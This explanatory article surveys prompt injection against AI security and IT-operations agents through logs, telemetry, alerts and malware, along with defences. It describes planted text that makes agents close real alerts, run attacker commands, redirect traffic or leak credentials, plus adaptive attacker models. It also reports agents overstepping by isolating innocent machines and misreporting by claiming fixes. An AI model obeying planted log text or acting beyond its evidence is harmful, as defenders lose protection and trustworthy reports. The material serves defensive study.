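Neither Pandey and Bhujang nor the Emerging Evaluations Project tested whether human analysts would notice a wrong summary. In *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Microsoft researcher Wilson suggests that this could be difficult. Wilson built a triage agent and altered one piece of evidence in each trial. Changing a single field controlled by the attacker could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning remained coherent, so that "the failure reads exactly like good work". Wilson recommends that SOCs first watch for alerts that an agent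 closes without telling anyone, but does not report in the abstract how often the verdict changed.

### Text aimed at AI in real malware

Real attackers have begun writing text for AI models to read, but the published cases involve malware and software packages rather than logs. The mechanism is much the same, because a model that analyses a suspicious file receives the attacker's text along with its own instructions.

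In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a piece of malware to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) found that it contained a message telling any AI model that read it to give a clean verdict. The researchers tested the message on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored it and continued their analysis. Blunt commands like this one also failed against Pandey and Bhujang's classifier. The malware seemed unfinished and displayed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, so it may have been an experiment.

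Planted text can also expose malware. The security company Koi found a malicious package posing as an extension for a popular code-checking tool. The package contained a sentence that the program never used, assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of this sentence. Text addressed to a model in a log could expose an attack in the same way.

By June 2026, at least one attempt was more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac spyware that the researchers attribute, with high confidence, to a group aligned with North Korea. The spyware contains 38 false system messages, formatted like those of an automated analysis tool, about problems such as an expired session, too little memory or a full disk. The messages are apparently meant to make the model stop or refuse the analysis, which could help the attacker almost as much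 as a verdict that the file is harmless.

SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and did not report testing whether the messages could mislead a model. None of VirusTotal's static scanners detected the file at the time, but text aimed at language models would not explain why conventional scanners missed it. Apple's built-in protection recognised the file by its hash, a digital fingerprint that can be matched without understanding the contents.

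Later accounts can misreport such an attempt as a success. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that the malware manipulates AI triage tools, "causing them to misinterpret or abort analysis". SentinelLABS reported only that the malware's developers had tried this. The entry also says that the manipulation enables data theft, but the spyware can steal data whether or not it fools an analyst's model.

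SentinelLABS lists two other recent cases. The Hades malware, which spread through the software supply chain, began with a false header for AI tools. The leaked code of Shai-Hulud contained a string meant to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing it. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, describes a further case, GuardBreaker, as "a very simple attempt at prompt injection".

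*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) explains how one such header might work. A poorly designed tool that gives the start of a file to a language model might refuse to continue, or judge the file before reaching the malicious code. Conventional methods that look for known patterns or suspicious behaviour would still work. The trick is therefore most useful against defenders who use a language model to choose which files to examine further.

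These reports are good evidence that attackers are trying to mislead defenders' models with planted text, but nobody appears to have documented a real attack in which this worked. Evidence from logs would be especially hard to find because log entries usually stay with the organisation that was attacked, whereas malware circulates through public services where any researcher can examine it. A successful attempt might also look like a correctly closed alert. However, the text would remain in the log, so a SOC that kept its records could find it by searching for sentences addressed to a model.

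## Agents that act on what they read, 2025 to 2026

A misled agent with tools can do harm directly, because it issues commands based on its conclusions with the defender's credentials, whereas a misleading summary does harm only if somebody relies on it. An attacker who can insert text into a log usually lacks permission to change the defender's firewall, but the agent that reads the log may have it.

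Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. In the usual example, a compiler, which turns code into a working program, has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The operating system allows this because it checks whether the compiler may write to the file, not who chose it. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that read logs and alerts. These agents may act on an attacker's text using permissions the organisation deliberately gave them.

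An agent can do three kinds of harm in this way. It can hide an attack, for example by closing an alert. It can use a defence against its owner's systems, for example by isolating a healthy server. It can also carry out a command the attacker chose.

### A forensic agent

Nakajima demonstrated versions of all three on an agent that investigates computers with Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many machines and can also run commands on them. The attacker had already taken over one Windows machine and left text where the agent would collect it. In the first demonstration, the agent reported that it had found no threat. In the second, it called a legitimate Microsoft update task malicious and invented reasons, which could lead staff to investigate the wrong thing. In the third, it ran the attacker's program with Velociraptor's high privileges. Nakajima also showed the agent running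 commands on a connected Linux machine and sending data to the attacker.

Nakajima measured only how often the text hid evidence, which it did in 381 of 800 trials across four models. When the analyst's request used the strictest wording, the text failed on three models but still misled gpt-oss-120B in 12% of trials.

Limiting the agent to an ordinary investigator's permissions blocked the attacks that ran commands, but did not stop the agent from hiding evidence or accusing a harmless program, because it needs no special permissions to write a false report.

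### Attacks that vanish from the queue

An agent can also hide attacks from analysts when no attacker has manipulated it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that decides which alerts analysts should see. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attack cases that earlier stages of the system had detected, so the share of all attack cases that reached an analyst fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

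These losses occurred when the model read real records of an attack and classified them as harmless. None of its answers cited an event that was missing from the evidence, so hallucination was not the cause. The errors were probably ordinary mistakes, because the study tested an adaptive attacker with a cover story separately. An attacker with a cover story would be trying to mislead a model that already dismisses at least a third of the attacks it is shown.

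### Over-reaction

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested for the opposite mistake, containing too much, with a simulated break-in that starts with a phishing email and continues through stolen credentials to an attempt to steal data. The defending agent has 15 steps in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Meanwhile, a second language model plays the attacker and continues the attack. Four models each played 40 episodes.

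| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes with any | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

The models always identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against innocent targets too. On average, about three in ten containment actions were wrong.

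Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful, and Barnes credits it with partial calibration, meaning that it is somewhat better at judging when to act. But most of its advantage comes from acting less often. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek or Gemini to hit a wrong target, and in 15 of the 40 episodes it contained nothing even though an attack was under way. Although it took longer to act, it checked trusted evidence about the target before only 39% of its containment actions, compared with 37.5% for GPT-5.2.

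Most of the wrong containments seem to come from over-reaction rather than prompt injection, although every scenario contained text meant to mislead the agent. Barnes counted an injection as successful when something from the planted text, such as a domain name, appeared in one of the agent's tool calls. Blunt planted instructions worked in at most 7% of episodes, complex ones in at most 10%, and text that fitted the context of the incident in 15% to 25%. Even added together, each model's three rates account for less than half of its episodes with wrong containment.

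The split is not exact, because there was no comparison group without planted text. Such text could make an agent more prone to see threats in general without any of its words appearing in a tool call. A sensible search of the logs for a planted domain name would also count as a successful injection. The instructions listed every containment tool with usage examples, which may have encouraged the models to use those tools.

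The scoring system also favored acting, at least in theory. It rewarded correct containment, capped the penalties for wrong containment and did not penalize letting the attacker continue. Sonnet 4.5 therefore got the lowest overall score, even though it had the fewest wrong containments. Barnes warns against using that score alone to decide whether a model is ready for use. In a preliminary experiment, Barnes trained a small model on the components of this score, and it still took a wrong containment action in 70% of episodes.

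The first five triage agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues all missed at least 40% of attack alerts, which seems to conflict with these results, but the tasks were different. Those agents had to find attacks among mostly harmless alerts, while the agents in OpenSec faced a real incident and had tools for stopping it. A model may miss attacks in the first task and intervene too readily in the second, so a good triage result is little evidence that it is safe to let the model isolate machines.

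### Defences turned on their owner

An attacker could exploit an agent's over-reaction without writing anything for the model to read. In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham warned that a forged attack could make an IDS block an important machine. An agent that acts on weak evidence has the same weakness, and it can do more than block addresses. In a workshop paper on limiting what such agents may do, Addington gives the example of isolating a domain controller, the server that checks staff logins on a Windows network. Everyone in the organisation might then be unable to log in, including the people who would have to reverse the decision.

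*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) notes that a central management system may carry out a recommendation to block an address or stop a program on every computer it manages. A bad recommendation then causes an outage, whether the model invented a detail or an attacker influenced the model.

In a 2026 case study, Nguyen tested attacks on a deployed security system in which a language model read the logs and could change the firewall. The attacker had no access to the security operations centre and could only generate activity on a monitored machine. Without defences, the system took a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one, it blocked the gateway connecting its owner's network to the outside. With Nguyen's full defence in place, none of the eight attacks succeeded.

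Nguyen argues that earlier research on prompt injection in SOCs stopped at the model's output, such as a wrong label or bad advice. Nguyen followed the attack through to a changed firewall, which is strong evidence that such an attack can succeed from start to finish. But testing one model in one deployment is too little to estimate reliably how often attacks succeed. Even if the eight scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 76%.

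### False repairs in IT operations

The most detailed study of attackers' commands concerns "AIOps" agents, which companies use to find out why a service is failing and repair it. These agents read much of the same telemetry as security agents and often have broad permissions to change systems.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only use a company's public website or service and knows nothing about the agent. Applications often record the input that caused an error, so the attacker can plant text in the telemetry by sending input that causes errors. The planted text gives a plausible explanation for the errors and a repair that would make the system less secure. The errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent's investigation.

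The researchers tested three applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs, and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to install software from a malicious source, return to an old version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent adopted the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials (96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1).

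Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard prompt-injection phrasings in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In just over half of those trials, the agent recognised that someone was attacking the application. The successful text offered the agent an easy way to complete its task rather than asking it to abandon the task, and the agent had no independent reason to think the text's explanation was false.

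The agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. A person asked to approve the repair would have seen the false explanation next to accurate details that an outsider could not easily know.

The 90% figure counts repairs that the agent proposed or carried out, not completed break-ins. Another language model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers checked 20 of those judgements by hand and found no errors. More importantly, the applications had no real faults, so the agent had no true explanation to weigh against the attacker's. An agent investigating a real failure might find better evidence elsewhere.

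The format of the telemetry also affected how often the attack succeeded. The hotel service was the hardest to attack because it recorded only request URLs, and URL encoding garbled the planted text. The attack still succeeded there about four times in five.

Researchers who had worked on these agents earlier had assumed that telemetry was trustworthy, as had many designers of security agents. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites this experiment and treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

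### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Shah tested whether agents that debug cloud systems would run commands planted in logs. Shah's benchmark, LogJack, contains 32 attack texts and 10 harmless ones that describe ordinary errors or past repairs. Shah placed them in real Amazon cloud resources and ran each text five times on eight models in April 2026. The test software intercepted the models' commands, so nothing harmful ran.

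The agents in the table had permission to fix problems, except in the last column, where they had instructions to investigate and report but not repair anything.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the planted text | Ran a dangerous command after reading harmless logs | Ran the planted command when told not to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% | 30.0% |
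| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

Shah concludes that noticing an attack and resisting it are different abilities, citing Claude Sonnet 4.6, which noticed the planted text in 115 of 160 trials but ran a dangerous command in 31. The model came up with those 31 commands itself while investigating, and none was the planted command.

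These totals do not prove the point, since 115 and 31 add up to less than 160 and the model may never have done both in the same trial. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.6. Other results support Shah's conclusion better. GPT-4o and Devstral noticed the text about equally often, but GPT-4o ran the planted command more than three times as often. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that a command was suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. A SOC that tests only whether a model can spot planted text could therefore misjudge how safe the model is.

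The models again over-reacted to harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often after reading harmless logs than after reading logs containing an attack, so the attacks can't explain most of that behaviour. Llama ran dangerous commands after 44% of harmless logs. Some of these logs described completed repairs, and a model that treats such a record as an instruction is dangerous even without an attacker.

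Telling the models not to act was very effective for all of them except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30% of trials. But the instruction also prevents legitimate repairs, and it would not stop planted text from corrupting the agent's report. Shah gave the agents tools that accepted any command, so a real agent with narrower tools should be harder to exploit.

### Blocked requests that reached the agent anyway

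At the DEF CON 34 conference in August 2026, the Israeli security company Tenet demonstrated attacks through three widely used services. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes the company's account. In the first attack, Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded its text. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed instructions planted in that text and changed settings to send the organisation's website visitors to a domain the attacker controlled. It then reported that it had solved the problem. Tenet said this worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code.

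The firewall worked correctly, and by recording the request it also delivered the attacker's text to the agent.

Another attack passed through two agents. Sentry, a service that collects reports of software errors, has an AI agent that suggests repairs. That agent adopted a false repair from a report the attacker had written, then passed it on as its own advice to a coding agent, which trusted it. In the third attack, a false alert in the monitoring service Datadog led Claude Code to run a command and reveal cloud credentials.

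Tenet also used one AI session to develop an attack on another. Each refusal gave the attacking session information about what wording the target would accept. Automatic blocking can help an adaptive attacker in a similar way.

Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. Tenet also sells protection against misbehaving agents. The news coverage doesn't say which model Claude Code was running. According to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, a user must also ask the agent to review and fix the errors, which is a normal request. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests.

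In an earlier project, Tenet used false error reports to get AI coding assistants to run its test code. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, this worked at over 100 companies, one of them a technology firm in the Fortune 100. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem in June 2026. Although these were coding assistants rather than security agents and the code was only a test, the result is better evidence than laboratory success rates that agents in ordinary use will act on an outsider's text.

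Many of the other figures come from models that had successors by December 2026, including both models in Pasquini and colleagues' study, all eight in LogJack and all four in OpenSec. GPT-4.1 resisted false repairs somewhat better than GPT-4o, so the older success rates may be too high for current models. But Tenet's experiment suggests that an attacker can now use a model to help adapt the text to its target.

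### False memories and altered runbooks

Some agents save notes for later tasks, so text that an attacker plants in a log can influence them long after they read it. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that attackers could use Tenet's method to leave backdoors in an agent's memory, settings and tools. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical help-desk agent that reads a false log entry saying a user named Bob is an administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator rights and records this in its memory. In a later session, it trusts Bob's requests because of that note.

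Most published measurements come from personal assistants. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent emails with hidden instructions to five types of agent. The agents stored the false information about 98% of the time, and it influenced a later task about 60% of the time. The attacker could not access the agents' memory directly or choose what the user would ask later.

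In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found that newer models are not always harder to mislead. A reusable attack text planted false memories in GPT-5.4 in over 97% of cases and in GPT-5.5 in over 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, storing 15 false memories in 200 tests that concerned an agent's actions. The full attack, in which an agent stores a false memory, retrieves it and acts on it, succeeded in up to 66% of agent tests.

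A SOC's agent may also consult runbooks, written procedures for particular problems. An attacker might be able to alter a runbook, but it is easier to claim in a ticket or log that the procedure has changed. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested network-management agents with such claims, along with false approvals and emergencies. Without defences, three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack trials. The rate may be much lower for the larger models that a well-funded SOC would use.

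Reference material from the internet is easier for an outsider to influence. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested agents that use a library of 8,651 security write-ups to look for exploitable flaws in software. The researchers added false write-ups that each took 30 to 60 minutes to prepare. When they withheld correct write-ups on the same subject, Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro adopted the false claim in all 23 combinations of model and exercise compared.

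The agents did much better when they could check a claim. In one exercise, an agent read the false write-up but rejected it because the program's code contradicted it. In another, the agent believed a false claim about the behaviour of outside software that it could not inspect. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, but both accepted others. Park and colleagues conclude that the available evidence matters more than the difficulty of the exercise. A newly discovered flaw is the worst case, because a false write-up may appear before the software's maker has published anything that contradicts it.

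## Defences for language-model pipelines and tests against adaptive attackers, 2025 to 2026

Some defences against planted text make a model less likely to accept it, but they can't guarantee that it won't, because they depend on how the model reacts to wording that nobody has tested. Others limit the harm when the model does accept the text, and these can sometimes offer a guarantee because ordinary software enforces the limit whatever the log contains.

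### Filters, labels and fixed answers

The defences that need the fewest resources change the prompt or the form of the answer. Pandey and Bhujang compared three of them with an unprotected model. The first put each log field inside a labelled tag and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model read them. The third used the tags without the filter and restricted the answer to a fixed form, such as one of three verdicts.

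The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 17.3% with labels, 13.2% with labels and the filter, and 11.8% with labels and fixed answers. Labels with fixed answers had the lowest average, but were not the best defence against every attack.

| Planted text and task | No protection | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
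| False claim of authority, advice | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated structure, advice | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

In classification and advice, labels alone worked best against false claims of authority. With 120 malicious entries in each condition, the gap between 15% and 22% could be due to chance, but the gap between 15% and 33% probably isn't. Pandey and Bhujang think a model forced to choose between two verdicts gives more weight to the false claim, but this doesn't quite fit their design, which also allowed a third verdict, "suspicious". They did not test the filter and fixed answers together.

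Karanjai and colleagues combined filtering, stricter instructions and output checks. Together these cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

Commercial filters did far worse in Shah's tests on realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged 1 of the 32 malicious texts and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's filter does not inspect what an agent's tools return, so it never examined the logs. An open-source classifier also caught one malicious text and wrongly flagged one of the ten harmless ones. The filters recognised the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log format. Shah attributes the misses to timestamps, service names and error messages, which make a planted command look like routine operations. A SOC that tests a filter by pasting in a suspicious sentence could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works on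 logs.

Making a filter more sensitive brings back the base-rate problem, since nearly all log entries contain no planted text. A filter can also delete evidence. If it removes part of a malicious URL, the model may no longer recognise the attack.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can instead train the model itself. Usually, software marks the untrusted part of the input, and training rewards the model for answering the user's request and ignoring instructions in that part.

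Meta-SecAlign, the strongest earlier method for this kind of training, resisted fixed attacks but not adaptive ones. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 27-billion-parameter model and tested the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted text to try to divert agents from their tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time. An attacking model that could revise its text up to 800 times per task succeeded on 78.8% of tasks, compared with 81.3% when the target model lacked this training.

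Chen and colleagues identified two weaknesses in the older method. It trained on weak, fixed attacks, and it also discouraged the model from moving far from its original behaviour. That second feature preserves general ability, but here the original behaviour includes obeying planted text. Their replacement minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(g|x) ÷ π₀(g|c)] − β log [π(b|x) ÷ π₀(b|c)] )

Here x is an input with planted text and c is the same input without it. The good answer g does what the user asked, and the bad answer b obeys the planted text. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from the original model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The older method used x in all four places, so it compared the new model with the original model's behaviour on input containing the planted text. That was an easy standard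 to beat, because the original might well give the bad answer a higher probability on such input. The new loss uses the original model's behaviour on clean input instead. As a result, training puts the most weight on examples where the planted text most changed the original model's relative probabilities for the two answers.

To strengthen the training attacks, another language model proposed eight versions of each planted text and a judge scored the results. This process repeated 30 times, and the model then trained on the most effective version. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model. Reusing the finished attacks to train the 27-billion-parameter model took 7 hours on 8 GPUs.

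The adaptive attack's success rate on AgentDojo fell to 8.8%, and the larger model's performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The adaptive attack succeeded on seven of only 80 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%.

It is less clear how much this would help a SOC. The training teaches a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data, but a triage model has to use untrusted data as evidence. A false statement that the activity was approved maintenance isn't an instruction, so the model hasn't been trained to ignore it. On another benchmark, planted text closely related to the user's task succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.6% for all planted text, though the related text was an instruction rather than just a false statement. A SOC that rents a model from a vendor also can't retrain it this way and has to rely on the vendor's training.

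### Telemetry without free text

He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, propose removing most free text from telemetry before the agent sees it. Their system records events in fixed fields, such as a payment service changing from "ready" to "degraded" with one of its three copies still working. It stores error messages and request text separately, and the agent must request them. Software then checks that nobody has altered the text and delivers it labelled as untrusted.

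He and Yu planted 50 instructions in web headers and error reports. Of these, 39 misled an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it read ordinary text logs, and 31 did when the logs were in a common structured format. None succeeded with the new records. The agents also diagnosed faults more accurately and saved money by reading 88.8% less text.

In 48 of the 50 trials, however, the agent never opened the separate text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can't follow instructions in text it doesn't read, but only two trials per version of the system tested whether the labels work. He and Yu acknowledge that the labels give no formal guarantee once the agent opens the text. The experiment also used fixed planted texts and a model that was about two years old.

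The faults were problems such as crashes, memory leaks and slow connections, which an agent can often diagnose from numbers and status changes. Security investigators need the text more often, because it may contain the only evidence of an attack. The system also requires companies to change how their software records events, which is much more work than adding a filter.

### Limits outside the model

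Shah recommends giving agents as few tools as possible and requiring a person to confirm any command that changes a system. IANS, an advisory firm, gives similar advice and adds that each agent should have its own identity with minimal permissions. Shah didn't test these limits, but an agent that really has read-only access to logs can't be tricked into changing a firewall. Read-only access doesn't prevent false reports, as Nakajima's forensic agent showed.

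Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because an agent that has accepted a false explanation shows it to the reviewer alongside the proposed action, perhaps with accurate details it added. Approval helps most when the reviewer also sees the original record and can check the action's target against a source the attacker doesn't control.

In Nguyen's defence, every value in a privileged command, such as the address to block, must come from a trusted field that ordinary software extracted from the log, not from the model's free-text reasoning. If planted text names the company's gateway as the attacker, the model can repeat the claim, but the software won't block the gateway on that basis.

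The full set of defences, including this one, reduced the number of scenarios with harmful actions from three of eight to none. With only eight scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 37%. A correctly extracted value can also be the wrong target. For example, a connection's source address may be accurate but belong to an innocent company whose server the attacker has hijacked.

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes Agent-Lock, a software layer between the agent and the tools that carry out its actions. The agent must submit each action in a fixed format with its target and supporting evidence. A rule engine checks lists of important machines, staff roles, approved maintenance and the reliability of the evidence, then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The design also limits how many disruptive actions an agent can take in a given period and forbids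 any sequence of actions that would cut off monitoring or login systems.

Addington proves that an agent behind Agent-Lock can't take an action classed as disruptive against a machine in the most critical group. The rule blocks every such action regardless of what the log contains, so changing the log can't change the outcome. The proof assumes that the list of critical machines is correct, that the tools do only what the engine allows, and that the attacker can't alter the engine or the list. It also assumes that the attacker controls at most one log record per decision, although the argument would hold for any number.

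The guarantee doesn't cover less critical machines, missed attacks, or harmful actions not classed as disruptive. It also stops the agent from isolating a critical machine that an intruder has taken over.

Addington tested only the checks on single actions, using 50 artificial incidents with five runs each. The unprotected agent took a destructive or incorrect action in 14% of runs on harmless anomalies and 22% on hostile logs. Agent-Lock reduced both figures to zero, refused 6% of valid actions and added an average of 54 milliseconds of delay. When Addington switched off the check on where evidence came from, 8 of 10 planted texts succeeded. This result is hard to reconcile with the unprotected agent's 22%, since those ten cases made up two-thirds of the hostile logs.

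### Separating control from data

The strongest designs stop untrusted text from determining what the agent does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. In one of the paper's patterns, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside data, so the data can change the contents of a step but can't add a new one.

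CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published that year, divides the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. The other reads the untrusted data and extracts the values the program needs, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every action. For example, the software could refuse to send a password to an address that came from a log entry.

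Related designs label data and carry the labels through the agent's work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one called FIDES, which labels messages and tool results by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and can hide a result from the model behind a placeholder. Another, RTBAS, reportedly prevented every targeted attack on AgentDojo with a small loss of usefulness.

Such labels are hard to maintain over a long investigation. If an agent summarises 40 trusted records and one untrusted record together, a cautious system has to treat the whole summary as untrusted, and soon the agent can do very little. If the system drops the label, the attacker's claim looks as reliable as everything else. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model, 48 of which lost restrictions on how a stored claim could be used. Summarising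 trusted and untrusted records separately would avoid much of the problem, but it would take more work and give each summary less context.

A fixed plan also suits some SOC tasks better than others. An agent can plan in advance to look up an address in three databases, but it can't easily plan a whole investigation, because each search depends on what it has just found. Even a perfect separation of control from data doesn't ensure that the data is true. The agent may follow its plan exactly, read a convincing but false log entry and conclude that the attack was harmless.

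### An attacker with a cover story

Jérémy Canale examined this last problem in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026). The study simulated a company with 200 staff and computer systems modelled on public descriptions of Google's. Its triage model had already been instructed to treat every field as untrusted data. The model removed most false alarms but also hid 31% to 44% of the detected attacks.

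Canale first added fixed, instruction-like text to fields an attacker could write to. This rarely worked. When the text appeared in every such field of an attack's own records, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, closed one case because of it and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. The larger Gemini 4 closed none. A SOC that ran only this test might conclude that its model was safe.

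Canale then had another language model write the planted text, see the verdict and try again. Without planted text, Flash-Lite had already wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases. The attacking model got Flash-Lite to close 6 of the other 27 on the first attempt and 15 within eight attempts, bringing the total to 34. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 cases without planted text and 4 more after one attempt, and three further attempts added none.

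The successful texts were plausible explanations, such as an authorised repair or a routine health check. Telling the model to treat log fields as data doesn't help against them, because they contain no orders for it to ignore.

This attacker's one unrealistic advantage was seeing every verdict. An outsider would usually have to guess the verdict from whether the defender reacted. Probing was also noisy, since the model classified the case as malicious in more than 80% of attempts. However, several explanations worked on the first attempt, before the attacker had seen any verdict on its own text.

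Limiting the model's authority helped somewhat. Canale added a rule that the model could close an alert only if it stated at least 90% confidence and the detector's risk score was below 0.9. The rule reduced the attacker's success rate against Flash-Lite within eight attempts from 56% to 30%. When no one was trying to manipulate the model, the rule revealed 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had hidden, but analysts received 4.6 more false alarms a day.

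### A training reward that favoured closing alerts

A SOC could try to fix these mistakes by training a model on its own past alerts. Canale tried this with a small open model, using supervised training on correct answers and then reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn a higher reward. The rewards, excluding smaller terms for citing evidence, were as follows.

| Model's verdict | Alert is an attack | Alert is harmless |
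|---|---|---|
| Close it | −1 | +1 |
| Send it for review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call it malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

These numbers look sensible, since closing an attack gets the worst score. But suppose that an alert has a probability p of being an attack. The average rewards are:

- Close: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- Review: 0.5p
- Malicious: p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

When the probability p that an alert is an attack is below 0.4, closing the alert has a higher expected reward than asking for review (1 − 2p > 0.5p) or calling it malicious. A model that learned this reward perfectly would therefore close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. It would ask for review only when the chance was between 40% and 50%, although doubtful alerts are the ones a SOC would want a person to see.

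The results fit this incentive. After one round of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts for attack types absent from its training data. After reinforcement learning, this rose to between 43% and 86% across six runs. A second round of supervised training instead of reinforcement learning cut it to 13%, and the model still closed 89% of false alarms.

Canale presents the incentive as a hypothesis, and some results do not fit a simple version of it. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger should have lowered the threshold from 40% to about 15%, but wrong closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose slightly in the other. Part of the reason may be that the training method compares rewards only within small groups of answers, which can cancel out the larger penalty. Reinforcement learning also reduced wrong closures from 27%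 to 16% when the training data included every attack type.

### Deciding first what the model may close

Canale's recommended system therefore restricts the model before it reads anything. Rare and severe warnings go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9. The model receives the rest and can close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 90%.

In three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's verdicts, while whether the other 25 did depended on those verdicts. Gemini 4 hid none of the 25 from analysts and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

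Zero failures in 25 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the model hides a share q of such attacks, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)²⁵. A standard 95% interval extends to the value of q at which that chance is only 2.5%:

q = 1 − 0.025^(1/25) ≈ 0.137

The result is therefore consistent with a model that hides about 14% of the attacks that depend on its verdict. When Canale ran the system on three new simulated periods, Gemini 4 hid four attacks, which would be 16% if about 25 attacks again depended on its verdict.

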